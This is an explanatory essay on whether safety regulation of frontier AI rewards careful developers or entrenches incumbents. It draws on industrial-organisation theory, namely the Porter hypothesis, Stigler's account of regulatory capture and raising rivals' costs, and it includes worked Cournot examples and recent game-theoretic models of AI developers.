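# Does safety regulation advantage careful AI developers or entrench incumbents?

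## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Safety regulation of frontier AI means laws that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to look for dangers in those models and reduce them. The dangers include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over an AI system. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. A developer's safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time it spends on reducing the risk of harm. Supporters of regulation expect it to help developers that invest more in safety, because their rivals would have to invest too. Critics expect it to protect companies that are already large, because newcomers could not afford to comply.

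A rule requiring every frontier developer to have its models tested before release is enough to show the disagreement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a rule of this kind in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal to Congress would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined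 legislation that would also place evaluators inside the companies and limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In his view, the plan imposes fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb, and it "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. The June thresholds would seem to spare most of those models, but they do less for a startup that is growing towards the frontier. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the mandatory audits and evaluations in a similar proposal from OpenAI as a "tollbooth" that a startup meets when it tries to enter the frontier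 tier. Whether these requirements keep startups out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audits and evaluations, and OpenAI's proposal settles neither.

### Careful firms and established firms

The dispute conflates being careful with being an incumbent. A careful developer invests more in safety than rivals of similar size. An incumbent already sells in the market, while an entrant is trying to start. Anthropic is an incumbent that presents itself as careful, so if a law raised its profits, we could not tell from that alone whether the law had rewarded carefulness or incumbency. Carefulness is also harder to observe than age or size, and a company can lose it.

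Combining these properties gives four kinds of firm, and supporters and critics of regulation agree on what would happen to two of them. Both expect the careful incumbent to gain, supporters because its rivals must now do the testing it already does, and critics because it can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. Both expect the careless entrant to lose, which supporters see as the rule working and critics see as the loss of a competitor. They disagree about the careless incumbent and the careful entrant. Supporters think the careless incumbent loses its head start and the careful entrant gets credit for work the market had ignored. The critics' argument implies that the careless incumbent gains, because it can afford to comply and is protected from new competition, while the careful entrant never reaches the market.

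Which account is right depends heavily on how the cost of compliance varies with a firm's size. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, as when a café pays the same fee for its hygiene licence whether it serves fifty lunches a day or five hundred. A per-unit cost grows with sales, like the child-proof cap that a drug maker has to put on every bottle. The following table uses invented figures to show how this difference affects the four kinds of firm. In one version of the rule, every developer must spend $20 million a year on safety testing, and in the other, 0.2% of its revenue.

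| Kind of firm | Yearly revenue | Testing budget before the rule | Extra cost if all must spend $20 million | Extra cost if all must spend 0.2% of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful incumbent | $10 billion | $20 million | none | none |
| Careless incumbent | $10 billion | $5 million | $15 million (0.15% of revenue) | $15 million (0.15%) |
| Careful entrant | $100 million | $200,000 | $19.8 million (19.8%) | none |
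| Careless entrant | $100 million | $50,000 | $19.95 million (19.95%) | $150,000 (0.15%) |

The percentage rule charges firms for carelessness, regardless of size. The flat rule also favours the careful incumbent over the careless one, but it costs both entrants about a fifth of their revenue, and the careful entrant saves almost nothing from its earlier effort. A rule can therefore help careful firms while shutting out new ones. Exempting small firms would remove the burden on both entrants and remove any reward for the careful one. It would also leave their models untested, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and customise.

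Writers disagree about how large the fixed part would be for frontier developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that compliance costs are fatal to startups living on venture funding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a rule with a high enough computing threshold would apply only to organisations with large resources, for which compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of development. Training costs lend this some support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and expected the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. A testing bill of a few million dollars looks minor by comparison, but delays also cost money,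 because a startup that waits two months for an evaluator goes on paying its staff while it has nothing new to sell.

Critics use two further terms when discussing these costs. A barrier to entry is a cost or legal requirement that keeps some new firms out of a market, such as a city's rule that every taxi must hold one of a limited number of licences. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry's interests at the expense of the public's, as can happen when taxi owners sit on the board that decides how many licences to issue. The first is an effect and the second a cause, but either can occur without the other. Honest officials may unintentionally write a rule that keeps new firms out, and a captured regulator may be lenient with all firms.

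Capture is a real concern with AI testing because developers hold most of the expertise. Khan observes that evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, current methods and the developers' own talent, none of which the US government now has. Khan adds that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. The heads of the large developers also disagree about who should oversee them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours a standards body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees, and that would begin with voluntary reviews.

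### Why developers may spend too little on safety without a rule

The case for regulation rests on an externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller of a product. Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure in which many of the harms from AI systems fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is a system that someone uses to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, and the developer doesn't pay for it.

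Suppose a developer would have to pay for one tenth of the harm its model causes. Another dollar of testing is financially worthwhile to the developer only if it prevents at least ten dollars of harm, because only then does the developer's expected bill fall by at least a dollar. For society as a whole, testing is worth continuing until the last dollar prevents just one dollar of harm. The developer therefore has no financial reason to do testing that prevents between one and ten dollars of harm per dollar spent, even though society would benefit from it.

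Competition widens the gap. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. If each dollar of testing in the example also costs a dollar of profit through delay, the developer will stop testing while the next dollar could still prevent twenty dollars of harm. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company that invests more in safety deploys later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors whose money it needs to train its next model. Such a company might want everyone to test more but be unwilling to do so alone. A rule that binds all developers removes much of the penalty for waiting, because customers can no longer turn to a competitor that skipped the tests. This is the main reason to expect regulation to help careful developers, including new entrants if they can pay for the tests.

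Rivals can also benefit from a developer's safety work without paying for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms underinvest in safety research because it has high upfront costs and large spillovers, meaning that much of its value goes to firms that did not fund it. The usual reason to doubt that the threat of lawsuits will make a firm careful is that the firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it causes. The paper finds little sign of this problem among the major developers. A small entrant, however, could more easily go bankrupt before its victims received anything.

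Some pressures already push the other way. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks argues that product liability (a maker's duty to pay for harm from its product) and the market discipline developers without any system of approvals. Amodei, who wants the approvals, also believes in market pressure. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which prompts those companies to adopt it. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. Both men have an interest in the matter, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, but the mechanism is plausible and implies that careful developers already benefit somewhat from their care. Liability is the less certain pressure. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear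 whether existing law is adequate for AI, because harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

### Three versions of the Porter hypothesis

A more ambitious argument holds that regulation can benefit the regulated industry itself. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School made this argument about pollution in 1991, against the standard objection that firms would already have taken any profitable step. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Jaffe and Palmer complained that the idea was too loosely defined to test, and separated it into three claims.

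The weak Porter hypothesis is that well-designed regulation leads firms to innovate more in the area it regulates. For example, a limit on solvent fumes leads paint makers to develop paints with less solvent. The hypothesis can hold whether or not the paint makers end up richer. Jaffe and Palmer thought that under this version they would not, since a firm that already makes the most of its opportunities cannot gain from having fewer of them. For AI, the weak version predicts that a testing rule would lead to more and better research on testing.

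The narrow Porter hypothesis is that flexible regulation gives firms a greater incentive to innovate than prescriptive regulation does (Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2009, *New Insights on the Porter Hypothesis*). For example, restaurants can look for a cheaper way to keep meat cold if the law sets a maximum temperature, but not if it specifies the refrigerator. Similarly, an AI law might require that a model give no useful help to a novice building a biological weapon, or it might prescribe a particular list of test questions.

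The strong Porter hypothesis holds that the innovation prompted by regulation more than repays the cost of compliance, making regulated firms more competitive. For example, a bakery that has to cut its emissions might insulate its ovens and save more on fuel than it spent on insulation. People usually have this version in mind when they say that regulation is good for business, but Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2011) stress in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* that Porter claimed it for many cases, never for all regulation. In *Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI*, Chatterjee (2023) attributes to Porter the view that regulation harms innovation in a young industry and helps it in an older one, but none of the three versions includes this claim.

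Careful developers could benefit from regulation even if the strong version is false. In a footnote, Jaffe and Palmer add that firms that have already invested in cleaner technology, or are better than others at compliance, would prosper even under the weak version. A rule can lose the industry money overall while improving the position of the best-prepared firms relative to the rest. The footnote is about how prepared firms are, not how large they are, so it supports a prediction about careful firms but not about incumbents.

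### What would count as evidence

Five outcomes are relevant to the answer: safety spending, the profits of careful firms, entry, concentration and harm. If a testing rule helps careful developers, safety spending should rise most among the firms that had spent least, and careful firms should earn more relative to careless firms of the same size. The firms compared must be the same size because otherwise the advantages of scale would look like a reward for care. If the rule entrenches incumbents, fewer new firms should start selling frontier models than would have without it, and concentration, the share of sales that the few largest firms hold, should rise. All of these changes can happen together.

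All five outcomes are hard to measure. Safety budgets include paperwork that doesn't reduce risk, and Jaffe and Palmer encountered a related problem with pollution rules, where an industry's compliance spending depends on how it chooses to respond as well as on how strict the rule is. Training costs so much that few companies enter at the frontier whatever the law, so a year without newcomers is only weak evidence of a law's effect. Recorded harm may rise after a law passes simply because companies must now report incidents. Yet the rule exists to reduce harm, so a law that closed the market might still be justified if it averted a catastrophe. A law might also leave the market open and do nothing for safety. No study has yet measured all five outcomes for frontier AI.

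The evidence is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from economic theory, mathematical models of competition between AI developers, statistical studies of environmental rules, measurements of compliance cost by firm size, and before-and-after studies of privacy and medical device rules. Direct evidence about frontier developers comes from the first AI laws and from company lobbying, but it covers only a few years.

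## Economic theory of who gains from a safety rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit and most often seek protection from new competitors. Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that strict environmental rules can push firms into improvements that pay for themselves. If Porter and van der Linde's argument holds for AI, safety rules benefit firms that are good at safety, whereas if Stigler's does, they benefit firms already in the market, whatever their safety record.

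### Porter's argument and the ten-dollar bill

Porter and van der Linde argue that pollution is usually waste, meaning material or energy that a firm paid for but failed to turn into something it could sell. Managers overlook this waste because they have limited attention and have rarely measured it, and a strict rule makes them look for it. Some of what they find only makes pollution cheaper to treat, but some of it improves the product or the production process. The paper calls these improvements "innovation offsets". If they are worth more than the cost of compliance, the firm ends up richer than it was before the rule.

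Their evidence is mostly case studies. The electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but they eventually adopted a reusable cleaner that raised average quality and cut operating costs. The Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery firm that faced closure for breaching its water permits, spent $220,000 on a system that recycles its water. The system saved more than $115,000 a year, while a conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000 and barely met the existing rules.

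Porter and van der Linde think the net cost of compliance can fall as a rule gets stricter. A firm can meet a lax rule by fitting a filter to the end of the pipe, which costs money and improves nothing else. A strict rule may force it to redesign the process, and most offsets come from redesign. For this to work, they say, the rule should set a goal and let firms choose the method, encourage continuous improvement, and leave little uncertainty. They also give a reason for regulation that doesn't depend on hidden savings, and this is probably the most important part of the argument for a careful AI developer. While an industry is changing over to cleaner methods, a rule stops any one firm from gaining ground by putting off the investment.

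Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied in the same issue that offsets are special cases. On the traditional view, a firm that wants profit will already have made any improvement that pays, so forcing it to adopt a clean process it had passed up cannot make it richer. Alpay (2001), in *Can Environmental Regulations be Compatible with Higher International Competitiveness?*, quotes the three economists' formal version of this argument, that adding constraints to a firm's choices "can not be expected to result in an increased level of profits". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, the three economists also compared the $102 billion the US spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion.

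Porter and van der Linde replied that firms do overlook profitable savings. They cited Green Lights, a voluntary US government programme that advised companies on efficient lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the upgrades that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies hadn't made them until they joined. This is good evidence that firms miss savings, but it doesn't show that they needed a mandate, since the programme only offered advice to volunteers. A study of 29 chemical plants has a similar weakness. Only one of 181 steps to reduce waste at the source raised net costs, but the plants had chosen these steps, and they cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation. Porter and van der Linde concede that examples can't prove their general claim, which later researchers tested statistically.

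The argument from waste applies poorly to AI. A model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon doesn't indicate that its developer wasted computing power, and removing that ability saves the developer nothing. Some safety work improves the product, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, but developers already have a commercial reason to do that work. Porter was also writing about competition with foreign firms that the rule doesn't cover. Ambec and colleagues quote his 1991 essay in the 2010 version of their review as saying that strict rules often enhance advantage "against foreign rivals". A law that covers every developer selling in a country gives none of them that kind of advantage over the others.

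### Conditions under which a rule can raise profits

The point about constraints applies when a rule binds only one firm and that firm already maximizes its profit. It can fail if the rule also binds competitors, or if managers have aims other than the firm's profit. Most later theory supporting Porter starts from one of these exceptions.

Knowledge spillovers are the clearest case. Ambec and colleagues describe models by Robert Mohr and others in which competitors capture part of the return on a firm's research. As an invented example, suppose a research project costs a firm 10 and brings 6 to that firm and 6 to its only rival. Neither firm will pay for the project alone, because it would lose 4. If a rule makes both firms do such research, each spends 10, receives 12 (6 from its own project and 6 from its rival's) and gains 2. Neither firm had overlooked a profitable opportunity, because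 neither could have made this gain alone.

Other models concern managers' decisions within the firm. A manager who gives too much weight to the present will postpone an investment that costs money now and pays off later, and a rule requiring the investment overcomes the delay. Managers may also exaggerate the cost of a new technology to extract more money from the firm's owners, and Ambec and colleagues report a model in which regulation reduces how much managers can extract. However, Wagner (2006), in *The Porter Hypothesis and the Role of Innovation*, describes a model in which a manager with lopsided rewards may keep postponing the investment even after the rule takes effect.

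A safety rule may also help careful firms when customers would pay more for a safer product but can't tell which product is safer. In that case, a careful firm can't recover the cost of its care, and its rivals have no reason to match it. A mandatory test with published results would let the firm charge more for the care it already takes. A minimum standard can also help when buyers do see some difference. Ambec and colleagues cite a model in which a minimum standard for environmental quality may benefit every firm, because it moves them all to a position that none would have chosen alone.

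These results show that a rule can raise profits, but not that it is likely to. David Simpson and Robert Bradford modelled a domestic and a foreign firm whose research lowers both pollution and production costs. Innes (2006), in *Environmental Policy, R&D and the Porter Hypothesis*, quotes them as saying that an advantage from strict regulation is "not a general result". Wagner summarises a simulation by David Popp in which research had uncertain results. After regulation, profits fell on average and rose in only 8 to 24 percent of runs.

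For AI safety, spillovers are the most plausible of the three conditions, since every competitor can use a published method for testing a model. This also limits what a careful developer gains from a rule, because careless rivals can use the methods it paid for to comply.

AI executives may plausibly focus on the short term too, because a few weeks' delay can lose a developer customers. In the economists' models, however, the investment that managers postpone would have been profitable for the firm. Much AI safety spending protects people outside the company, so an executive who postpones it may be acting in the company's interest. A rule that requires such spending may then benefit the public without raising the company's profits.

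The argument about buyers holds only for some risks. A bank that uses a model to answer customers would pay for assurance that the model does not leak their data, which the bank cannot easily check itself. The bank has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, even if it could easily see that the model does so. For the first kind of risk, there are also alternatives to a government rule. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects private certifiers and insurers to supply trustworthy signals.

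### Rules that industry wants

Stigler asked why an industry would want regulation. His answer begins with the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry with political influence can seek subsidies, limits on entry, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. A cash subsidy would attract newcomers seeking a share of it. Stigler wrote that oil import quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, and that half that amount in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. But refiners were better off with quotas, because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

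Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The agency that insures bank deposits had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. Railways limited competition from trucks through rules that looked like ordinary road regulation. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, could carry at most 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one station could carry 14,000.

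Stigler also observed that politics can favour small firms. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, an industry rarely gets the rule that would maximise its total profit. Exemptions for small AI developers are as consistent with this pattern as with any theory of capture.

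Most of Stigler's examples come from agencies that set prices or issued licences, but safety regulation has a different history. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a reassessment by Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague. Peltzman points out that industries invariably resisted the environmental, worker-safety and product-safety rules of the 1970s. He therefore separates the creation of a rule, which industry often fights, from its operation, in which industry then plays a prominent part. Useful rules can also burden small firms unintentionally. Peltzman's examples are the tests that US law requires of new drugs and the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

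A company can gain from a rule that excludes none of its competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, gave the first formal model of a firm that profits by making its competitors' operations more expensive. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, explain that this strategy is more credible than predation, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive a rival out, and that it can be profitable in the short run and works even if the rival stays. They add that the traditional literature dealt with costs that grow with output. Fixed costs work differently, as the example below shows.

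In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist then serving as executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added an account of how such rules win support. He wrote that industry wants "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses", and that a well-made regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* named the theory after two groups that wanted limits on the sale of alcohol. The Baptists acted from religious belief, and the bootleggers stood to profit from illegal sales (Ballotpedia, *Bootleggers and Baptists*). The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers.

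In the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory, the Baptists may be sincere, and the theory can't be used to judge whether a rule is good. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude". A developer that invests heavily in safety and already sells in the market has both a safety motive and a commercial motive to support a rule, so its support is weak evidence of either.

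### A worked example

A small model separates the reward for care from the protection of incumbents. Suppose three companies could sell the same AI service: a careful incumbent, a careless incumbent, and a newcomer that takes no safety measures unless a rule requires them. The price is 100 minus the total amount they sell. Each unit costs 20 to supply, or 30 with safety measures, and the newcomer pays 250 to enter. Customers cannot tell which units are safe, so all units sell at the same price. Each company chooses the quantity that maximises its profit, given what the others sell. Economists call this Cournot competition.

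An extra unit brings in the price, but it also costs money to supply and lowers the price of everything else the company sells. The company stops expanding when these effects balance, which here happens when its output equals the price minus its unit cost. Its profit is therefore its output squared. With three sellers, each one's output is

(100 − 3 × its own unit cost + the sum of its rivals' unit costs) ÷ 4.

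Without a rule, the careful incumbent sells (100 − 90 + 40) ÷ 4 = 12.5 units and earns about 156. Each careless company sells (100 − 60 + 50) ÷ 4 = 22.5 units and earns about 506. The following table compares this outcome with the outcomes under three possible rules. Its last column subtracts the newcomer's entry cost of 250.

| Rule | Price | Careful incumbent's profit | Careless incumbent's profit | Newcomer's profit after entry cost |
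| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 42.5 | 156 | 506 | 256 |
| Safety measures mandatory | 47.5 | 306 | 306 | 56 |
| Safety measures mandatory, plus a fixed compliance cost of 100 | 53.3 | 444 | 444 | would lose 44, so stays out |
| Fixed compliance cost of 100 for paperwork, no safety requirement | 42.5 | 56 | 406 | 156 |

The safety requirement doesn't raise the careful incumbent's costs, because that firm already spends 30 a unit. Its rivals' costs each rise by 10 a unit, so they sell less and the careful incumbent's profit almost doubles, though entry is still profitable. Salop and Scheffman described this kind of increase in rivals' costs, but here the rule only makes rivals do what the careful firm already does.

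The fixed cost leaves only the two incumbents in the market. Each supplies about 23.3 units and earns about 544, or 444 after paying the fixed cost of 100. The careful incumbent's profit has risen from 156 to 444, and slightly more than half of that rise is a reward for care. The other 138 comes from the newcomer's absence, and the careless incumbent gains the same amount from it.

A fixed cost does not affect how much a company sells once it has decided to stay in the market, so it helps incumbents only by keeping a competitor out. A fixed cost of 50 would take 50 from every company and still leave the newcomer a profit of 6. Above about 56, the newcomer stays out, and incumbents prefer the safety requirement with the fixed cost to the requirement alone, as long as the cost is below about 238. A careful incumbent that sincerely wants the safety requirement therefore also has a reason to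 want expensive paperwork.

The careless incumbent's position resembles the history Peltzman described. The firm earns 506 without a rule and at most about 488 with one, so it should oppose the rule. If the rule is going to pass anyway, the firm should press for a fixed cost just high enough to exclude the newcomer.

The careful incumbent does worst under the rule that requires paperwork but not safety, losing almost two thirds of its profit. Its careless rival loses about a fifth, and the newcomer still enters. If the paperwork cost more than 156, the careful incumbent would be the first to leave the market.

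The results change if the newcomer insists on safety measures from the start. Without a rule, it would earn only 225 before its entry cost, because it would compete with a careless company that has lower costs, so it stays out. A safety requirement raises that figure to 306 and the newcomer enters, but adding the fixed cost of 100 keeps it out again. A rule that rewards care can also reduce a careful incumbent's profit. Here the incumbent earned 400 without the newcomer and earns 306 with it, so it may not welcome the safety requirement.

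The safety requirement and the fixed cost therefore have different effects, and lawmakers can change them separately. For example, they could keep the requirement and pay for the newcomer's paperwork, which would preserve both the safety measures and the third competitor.

### Size, research and uncertain harm

In the example, all the companies sell equal amounts once safety is mandatory, but real newcomers usually start small and have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost. A compliance cost that keeps newcomers out of a small market may also have little effect in a large one. If demand were higher, so that the price was 200 minus total output, a third company would earn about 1,806 before paying to enter, and a compliance cost of 100 would not deter it.

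Safety research could raise or lower the careful incumbent's profit. If rivals copy its methods and make their service safe for 5 a unit instead of 10, the careful incumbent earns 225 under the safety requirement instead of 306. If its own research cuts its safety cost to 5 while its rivals still pay 10, it earns about 452, and the newcomer is left with only 14 after its entry cost. A lead in safety research can therefore discourage entry even when the rule adds no paperwork. Innes allows for this kind of research in a model where two firms invest to reduce their compliance costs, the investment may fail, and the standard can also impose a fixed cost. In most of the numerical cases, committing in advance to tighter standards raised public welfare by encouraging research. This does not show that the firms became more profitable.

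The example's largest omission is harm. Its profits do not depend on whether anyone gets hurt, so it cannot show whether a rule is worth having. If safety measures prevent all harm to outsiders, we can roughly calculate how much harm would justify the rule. The safety requirement reduces the total of profits and buyers' gains by 525. Without it, the two careless companies would have sold 45 units, so the requirement is worthwhile if each of those units causes more than about 12 of harm. Including the fixed cost and the loss of the newcomer raises that threshold to about 13. On these numbers, the size of the harm matters more to the public than whether the newcomer gets in. Nobody knows the harm per unit for frontier AI, where the worst harms have not happened and estimates of their probability differ enormously.

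## Mathematical models of AI developers under safety rules

The example in the previous section left out two features of frontier AI. Developers sell models that other companies adapt, so a safety rule can apply to the developer or to the company adapting its model. Developers also race to be first, so the number of competitors can affect safety. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both situations as games. They specify who chooses what, in which order, and what each player earns, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own.

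### A weak rule that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals or law firms. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The model maker then invests in performance and safety, the specialist adds more of either, and the two share the revenue in fixed proportions. Either company can pull out, which leaves both with nothing. The key assumption is that customers pay for safety as well as performance.

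In the paper's basic example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally, and adding an amount x of safety costs a company x². Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost as much as the company's half of the extra revenue. Total safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875 from it (half of 0.5, minus a cost of 0.0625). Performance works the same way, and the rule doesn't affect it.

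Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 the market already delivers. If the model maker invests nothing in safety, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 before it can sell anything. The model maker then collects half of 0.4, or 0.2, without spending anything on safety. This is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing, and total safety falls to 0.4. The specialist's earnings from safety drop to 0.04.

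In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety, though just above 0.5 the specialist makes all of the safety investment. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever costs have this quadratic form and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. A rule on the model maker alone never backfires. In simulations, some weak rules still lowered safety even when the companies could renegotiate their revenue shares after learning the rule.

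The weak rule also leaves the model maker slightly richer and the specialist much poorer, even though only the specialist now does any safety work. Since the companies that make general-purpose models are often large incumbents and many specialists are startups, a law that regulates only the uses of AI could entrench incumbents even if it required no paperwork.

A rule on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the model maker must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives revenue of 0.5. Each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and total safety doubles. Promises alone could not achieve this. Once the model maker had added 0.5, the specialist would earn the most by adding only 0.25, which would leave the model maker with 0.125. The model maker can foresee this, so it would not add 0.5 without a rule that holds the specialist to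 its promise.

This result is the closest these models come to the strong Porter hypothesis, because both regulated companies gain more from the rule than it costs them. As with the shared research in the previous section, neither company could have secured the gain alone. The result also depends on customers paying for safety, which they have reason to do only for some risks. If they paid nothing for it, neither company in the example would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule would have no voluntary investment to reduce and a strong one would only add costs. The model has only one company at each stage, so it can't show whether a rule that enriches both would keep out a third.

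### Competing specialists and a provider that can leave

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the downstream companies. One provider sells access to a language model to several rival firms, such as travel agencies that want a booking chatbot. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete in quantities, as in the previous section's worked example. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties.

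In this model, minimum safety levels never reduce safety investment. A minimum at or below the level the firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier result to this model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

The difference arises from the models' assumptions. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds 0.25 to safety, however safe the model it receives, so the model maker's own investment raises the total. A weak rule fixes the total and removes that reason to invest. In Tsoy's model, the firms raise safety to their own target even without a rule. A provider that cuts back can already rely on them to fill the gap, so a weak rule gives it no new opportunity. The provider also negotiates its fees after investing, and a less safe model earns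 a lower fee.

The better model depends on the specialist. A hospital supplier that won't sell above a certain error rate behaves like the firms in Tsoy's model. A startup that can afford only one month of testing, whatever AI model it starts from, behaves more like the specialist in the model where a weak rule backfired.

Competition among the downstream firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because safer firms have lower costs and take sales from rivals. But the provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to customers. A moderate minimum safety level for the provider can therefore raise the industry's total profit, though it reduces the provider's own profit, since the provider had already chosen its most profitable level.

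If the safety minimum is too strict, the provider leaves the market. Its fee income grows with the number and size of its customers, but its spending on safety doesn't, so the minimum acts as a fixed compliance cost. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, but if there were several, the one with the fewest customers would presumably leave first, even if it was the most careful.

The model covers errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as developers add training data. It excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main target of frontier AI laws, and it assumes perfect enforcement. If companies could fake compliance, a strict minimum safety standard might drive an honest provider out of the market while a dishonest one stayed in.

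### A stricter standard for the incumbent

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a market in which safety pressure reduces an incumbent's lead, whereas critics fear that safety rules will add to it. An incumbent and an entrant each train a simple statistical model. Each divides its training data between examples that teach the most useful answers and examples that teach the safest ones. Since the two kinds of answer differ, training for safety reduces performance somewhat. A company whose safety violations exceed a limit suffers reputational damage, and the incumbent's limit is stricter because regulators and the public watch it more closely. Users choose whichever model performs better, so the entrant has to match the incumbent's performance.

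Even if the incumbent has unlimited data, the entrant can match its performance with a finite amount. The incumbent's safety limit caps its performance however much data it has, and the entrant's looser limit lets it exceed that cap. When the incumbent's data is limited but growing, the entrant must at first increase its own data at the same rate. Later, at the rate of improvement estimated for language models, the entrant needs only about 5.6 times as much data to match a tenfold increase in the incumbent's. Beyond a certain point, it needs hardly any more.

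The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly as the two limits converge. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the gap between the limits as the difference in the best performance each allows. When the incumbent has unlimited data, halving this gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 if the gap is wide and by about 15 if it is narrower. If the limits are equal, the entrant needs as much data as the incumbent.

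It would need just as much if neither company had a safety limit. So in this model, an equal standard neither creates a new barrier to entry nor lowers the one that the incumbent's data already creates. The model omits compliance costs, which would add to that barrier.

The entrant's whole advantage comes from being allowed to be less safe than the incumbent. A careful entrant that held itself to the incumbent's limit would not benefit from the looser rule, so this size threshold favours careless entrants. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and describe it as a race to the bottom. The advantage would shrink if the most useful answers were also the safest, or if users chose partly on safety. It might also be temporary, because an entrant that grows large will attract the scrutiny that slowed the incumbent, and the model does not determine whether the entrant would survive.

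### Why more competitors can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every firm. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of the total to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster if it arrives.

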